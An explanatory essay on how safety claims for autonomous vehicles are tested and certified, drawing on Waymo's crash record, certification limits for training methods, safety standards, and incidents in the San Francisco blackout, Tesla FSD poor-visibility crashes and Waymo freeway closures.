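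Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that Waymo's cars avoid many human mistakes. But crashes between human drivers can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as treating an unusual reflection as open road.

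Engineers can search for failures directly, using software that repeatedly adjusts the weather, the traffic or the position of an object to make the robot perform worse. One failure is enough to refute a claim that the robot is always safe, and it gives engineers something to fix. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. The search does not sample situations at random, so its results do not provide a failure rate, and it can only vary what someone has built into the simulator. It is most useful for finding which assumptions need a bound or a monitor before the robot meets the situation on a road.

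### Testing a training method

A company that retrains its software often might prefer to certify the training method once and then trust whatever it produces. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows why this is much harder than testing a single trained model. The tests it studies treat the method as a black box that engineers can run on any data, as often as they like, but cannot look inside. A valid test may certify a bad method no more than, say, 5% of the time, whatever the method and the distribution of the data.

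A company has two million labelled images and a method that trains a model on one million. It can easily test one trained model by training on the first million images and measuring the errors on the second. To certify that the method's models are wrong less than 10% of the time on average, it has to rule out that some very rare kind of image ruins the training whenever it occurs, giving a model that is always wrong, while every other training set gives a perfect model. If 10% of training sets contain such an image, the method's average error is 10%, and a valid test may certify it at most 5% of the time. But 81% of collections of two million images (0.9 × 0.9) contain no such image, and on these the method looks exactly like one that always works. The test can therefore certify even a perfect method at most 5%/0.81, or about 6%, of the time.

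In general, if the company has N examples, trains on n of them and wants to show that the error is below τ, the chance of certifying a perfect method is at most about

α / (1 − τ)^(N/n)

where α is the permitted rate of false certificates and the worst possible model is always wrong. For this to reach 100% with the figures above, N must be about 28 times n, or 28 million images. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, since 3/0.1 = 30, except that one trial is now a complete training run on fresh data. Luo and Barber prove that a simple test of this kind is close to the best available. Assuming that the method is stable, so that removing one training example changes the model's errors only slightly, does not help unless the stability is so strong that all training sets give nearly the same performance. And if a single error can be arbitrarily costly, no valid test certifies a good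 method more often than it may certify a bad one.

This result assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution, so it applies even when conditions stay the same. It limits a claim that Waymo bases on its figures, though not the figures themselves, which concern cars that actually drove. Waymo writes that its record strengthens its confidence in its process for approving new software and entering new areas. To an outsider, each release or city is one trial of that process, and ten good releases out of ten would still allow a failure rate of up to 26%. Waymo's engineers can look inside the process and may have better reasons for confidence, but those reasons are assumptions about how the system works, which others can examine.

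### How much record is enough

One reason to accept track records is that people may be hurt while engineers wait for stronger evidence. If Waymo's comparison is right, its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles, or about 155 per quarter at the current pace. Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. Nobody has proved that human drivers are safe either. Waymo's cars have also now driven 271 million miles, a distance that Kalra and Paddock thought would take a fleet decades, so the practical part of their objection is weaker than it was in 2016.

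Their objection, though, was about evidence before release, and Waymo collected these miles on public roads after release. The first passengers and pedestrians in each new place have to rely on something else. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by Infobae, adds that dashboards of total figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but he does not consider the federal data good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't have to disclose how many driverless miles they cover, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

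Waymo's driving record is better evidence of ordinary safety on the streets where it already operates than any available proof about its networks. Asking the company to stop driving on those streets until it has a formal proof of safety would be a mistake. The record is much weaker evidence of safety in a Canadian winter, because Waymo's cars have driven almost no miles in comparable conditions. To drive there, the company needs either a bound from physics or a cautious trial with supervisors on board.

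More data could settle some of this fairly soon. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet with two or fewer in 630 million miles would have shown a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo should reach that distance in the spring of 2028. To learn whether a record carries over to new conditions, companies would have to publish miles and crashes for each software version, road type and kind of weather, and predict the crash rate in each city before entering it. Showing that such predictions hold in at least 90% of cities would take 29 correct predictions out of 29, and the result would apply only to cities like those already tried.

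## Which assumptions deployed robots rest on, and how they have failed

A company that puts a robot on a public street has to choose its assumptions before all the evidence is in, and other people bear part of the risk if it chooses badly. These include robotaxi passengers, who agreed to the ride, and people who agreed to nothing, such as a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the robotaxi. Whether an assumption is tolerable therefore depends on how likely it is to hold, what the robot does when the assumption fails, and who is affected.

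### Restricting where the robot works

Operators rely most on the assumption that the robot stays within its operational design domain, or ODD. For a robotaxi, the ODD might be the streets of one city at up to 70 km/h, in any weather except snow and thick fog. The operator does not have to show that the car is safe in snow, because it keeps the car in the depot when snow falls. Hodge and colleagues write that safety claims apply only within the ODD.

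Some of its limits are easy to check. A car with a map and satellite positioning can determine which street it is on, and its route planner can exclude every street outside the permitted area. Weather is harder to check because it can change during a trip. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and at about 11 a.m. Waymo suspended its service until the forecast improved. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that before the suspension, a Waymo car had stopped on a flooded crossing and other drivers had to go round it. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another that was disabled in floodwater that morning.

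A car that leaves its ODD has to hand control to a driver or reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop in which a crash is unlikely. A car inside its ODD can still be unsafe, because its network may not have learned some of the situations there, such as rare traffic signs.

### What the standards ask about unknown hazards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two voluntary standards that deal with conditions nobody has foreseen. It covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera that works as designed. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous situations, the developer can improve the design or restrict the ODD. For unknown ones, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The developer sets a target in advance, then tests and searches for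 new hazards until the evidence meets it. If the target is at most one hazardous event per million miles, then by the rule of three, the developer needs about three million representative miles without one.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first issued in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard sets no pass mark for particular tests. Developers have to argue that they have searched thoroughly for hazards, explain what the product does outside its ODD, and keep measuring after release whether their claims are still true. A robotaxi company might claim, for example, that its remote staff answer 99% of requests for help within 30 seconds. If the measured share drops to 90%, the company has to revise every part of the argument that relied on that claim, even if no car has crashed.

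A developer who follows these two standards must explain in writing why it expects few unknown hazards, so an outside assessor can dispute the explanation. But neither standard can reveal what those hazards are.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The second issue of EASA's guidance on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act without human oversight. EASA asks developers to define the operational design domain of each learned component, show that the training data represent it, and monitor whether inputs stay within it during operation. Covering every combination of conditions is much harder than covering each condition separately, since ten conditions with five levels each give almost ten million combinations. EASA then proposed formal specifications in November 2025.

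### Eight hundred cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car first sends a request to the company's remote staff to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

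The assumption that failed was that cars would get a quick answer when they requested help. This is reasonable when traffic lights break down one at a time, because cars then need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once.

A remote assistance service with plenty of spare capacity can still fail abruptly. Suppose 800 cars each send one request per hour of driving, and 20 staff take 30 seconds to answer each one. The staff can answer 2,400 requests an hour, three times as many as they receive. If traffic lights that have gone dark raise the rate to five requests per hour of driving, the cars would send 4,000 an hour if none had to wait. The queue therefore grows until 320 cars are standing still and the other 480 send only 2,400 requests an hour, which the staff can just keep up with. Each request then takes eight minutes. These numbers are invented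 because, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars at a city hearing in March 2026.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

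Each car that asked for confirmation had detected its own uncertainty, so the monitoring inside the cars worked, but the monitoring of the fleet was weak. According to Waymo, requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. It added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights only after the suspension.

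Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer requests to remote staff. Waymo then depends less on those staff and more on the cars' own decisions at junctions. During the power cut, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. Mack Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026, partly because of how they handled junctions where traffic was directed by hand.

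### When stopping is the hazard

The cars' fallback was to wait at the junction, which may have protected their passengers but put other people at risk. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and dispatchers who called Waymo's emergency line were still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers made 31 calls to that line, lasting more than two and a half hours in total. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car at about 2.20 p.m., well before the backlog of requests that Waymo describes.

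The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stops new trips but does not immediately clear the cars from the road.

Waymo's account is milder. In January, its representative told the Commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its filing, Waymo mentions two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut, and it told the Commission that the event raised no safety issue for new rules to address. It did apologise for the disruption at the March hearing.

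The city concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Most of the additional emergency calls that day were unrelated to driverless cars. But the emergency line had already been a problem on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during another emergency without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. His distinction between management and software is useful, but the software affected operations by determining how often the cars requested help, and Waymo changed both.

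In the industry's classification, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies. He also observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff may have to free them in a particular order.

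This exposes a gap in fallback proofs that consider one robot at a time. Such a proof might count "stopped at a junction" as a safe state, which may be true for a single car on a quiet evening but not for 300 cars in the same district or for one car in front of a fire station. A proof for a fleet would have to show that only a limited number of cars stop in the same area and that certain streets stay clear. Stopped cars may also be unable to move again. Darius Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026.

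San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them. In an exercise, a company could test the assumption directly, for example by simulating requests from its whole fleet on an ordinary afternoon and measuring how long its staff take to answer.

### Poor visibility and late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary, and may need a warning when the system's view of the road gets worse. Tesla introduced software to detect this in mid-2021, when it began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

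The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some crashes, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

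At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 135 metres to stop. A warning must therefore come at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, neither the driver nor the cameras can see the obstacle in time, so the system has to warn the driver because of the fog itself.

This is difficult with cameras alone, because the system has to judge from a poor image how much is missing from it. A radar that detected a car where the cameras showed an empty road would reveal the problem. NHTSA has asked Tesla for all materials related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests support for radar, but it does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

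It is also unclear which conditions Tesla's customers believe FSD can handle. A footnote on the company's website says that drivers must actively supervise FSD. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists public statements that suggest otherwise, including Elon Musk's that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and the company's that it can drive in a whiteout. A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over when fog appears.

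In the same letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its warning about degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The letter does not give Tesla's reason, but it may have been false alarms, since drivers quickly tire of warnings that are mostly unnecessary. NHTSA has asked for counts of missed and false alarms, and for any trade-offs Tesla found when it tried to reduce unnecessary braking.

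Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also said that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

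NHTSA (2026) estimates that its investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles. Nine crashes in a fleet that large do not show that FSD is more dangerous than human drivers in fog, and NHTSA has so far raised concerns without concluding that there is a defect. The true number of crashes may be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying all of them consistently.

Even a timely warning works only if the driver can respond. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was on. If it was, both the system and the driver who was supposed to supervise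 it failed to respond to the closure.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

On freeways, Waymo's cars have continued when most human drivers would have stopped, the opposite of what they did in the power cut. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In January 2026, the Commission asked whether operators should again have to attest to on-road experience before expanding their ODDs, for instance to freeways or other new types of road. Waymo argued in its filing that established operators should not have to, which assumes that experience on city streets carries over to these roads.

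In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused its freeway service in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June for a software fix, and returned to freeways in July. Waymo's recall report describes more than a dozen such incursions (Brian Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it.

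The failed assumption was that the car would recognise when a road it normally used was closed or under police control. A map-based ODD check could not help, because the freeway was inside the permitted area. None of the public accounts mentions an alarm that could have triggered a fallback. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that the car sped up in the work zone and that police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

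In response, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, amended Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026 to ban its driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, and it was still in force when Waymo issued another recall on 20 November. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), but it continues to test there with specialists at the wheel.

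Waymo replies that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it calls the episodes largely isolated. In earlier disputes it has pointed to its low crash rates. But its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it provides no direct evidence about freeway work zones. The DMV was also concerned about what could have happened, since people were working in the zones the cars entered.

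The November incidents are more worrying than those in the spring because they came after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. They cast doubt on both the fix and the tests Waymo relied on to decide it was ready to return. Waymo also updated its software after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. A developer can test a fix on recordings of past failures, but the next closed lane or flooded street will look different.

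### Who has to prove what

Regulators responded very differently to these failures, and the severity of the harm does not explain why. Of the three, only the Tesla investigation involves a reported death, but drivers could keep using FSD while it continued. The freeway incidents led to a ban within a week, although Waymo reported no injuries.

Part of the explanation is that the burden of proof differs. Waymo needs a permit, so the DMV can shrink its ODD at once and leave the company to show that it can safely return to freeways. Tesla has already sold its cars to millions of people, and NHTSA has to establish a defect before it can order a recall. An assumption may therefore remain in use for years mainly because nobody has proved it false. A permit system can react faster, but it may keep a useful service off the road after a few incidents without injuries. If human drivers cause more crashes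 on the same freeways, the ban could lead to more deaths, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it does.

The table lists the assumptions behind these cases and how operators or regulators can check them.

| Assumption | How to check it | What it costs | What happens when it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is on a permitted road | Map and satellite positioning | Customers elsewhere get no service | The safety case no longer applies |
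| The weather is within limits | Forecasts, sensors and staff who can suspend service | Lost trips, some of them unnecessarily | Cars stop in floodwater or drive into it |
| The car recognises closed roads and police instructions | Supervised test drives and reviews of incidents | Slower expansion and test drivers' wages | The car drives on, and no alarm goes off |
| The system detects when its cameras are impaired | Counts of missed and false alarms, or a second type of sensor | Extra hardware and unnecessary warnings | The driver gets a late warning or none |
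| The driver is ready to take over | Driver monitoring | The driver cannot rest or do anything else | There is no working fallback |
| Remote staff answer quickly | Response times and exercises with the whole fleet | Staff who are idle on most days | Cars wait in junctions |
| A stopped car endangers nobody | Reports from emergency services and joint exercises | Retrieval crews and limits on fleet size | Cars block ambulances, fire crews and one another |
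| A software update has fixed the problem | Tests in places that played no part in the fix | A longer suspension | The failure recurs, often somewhere else |
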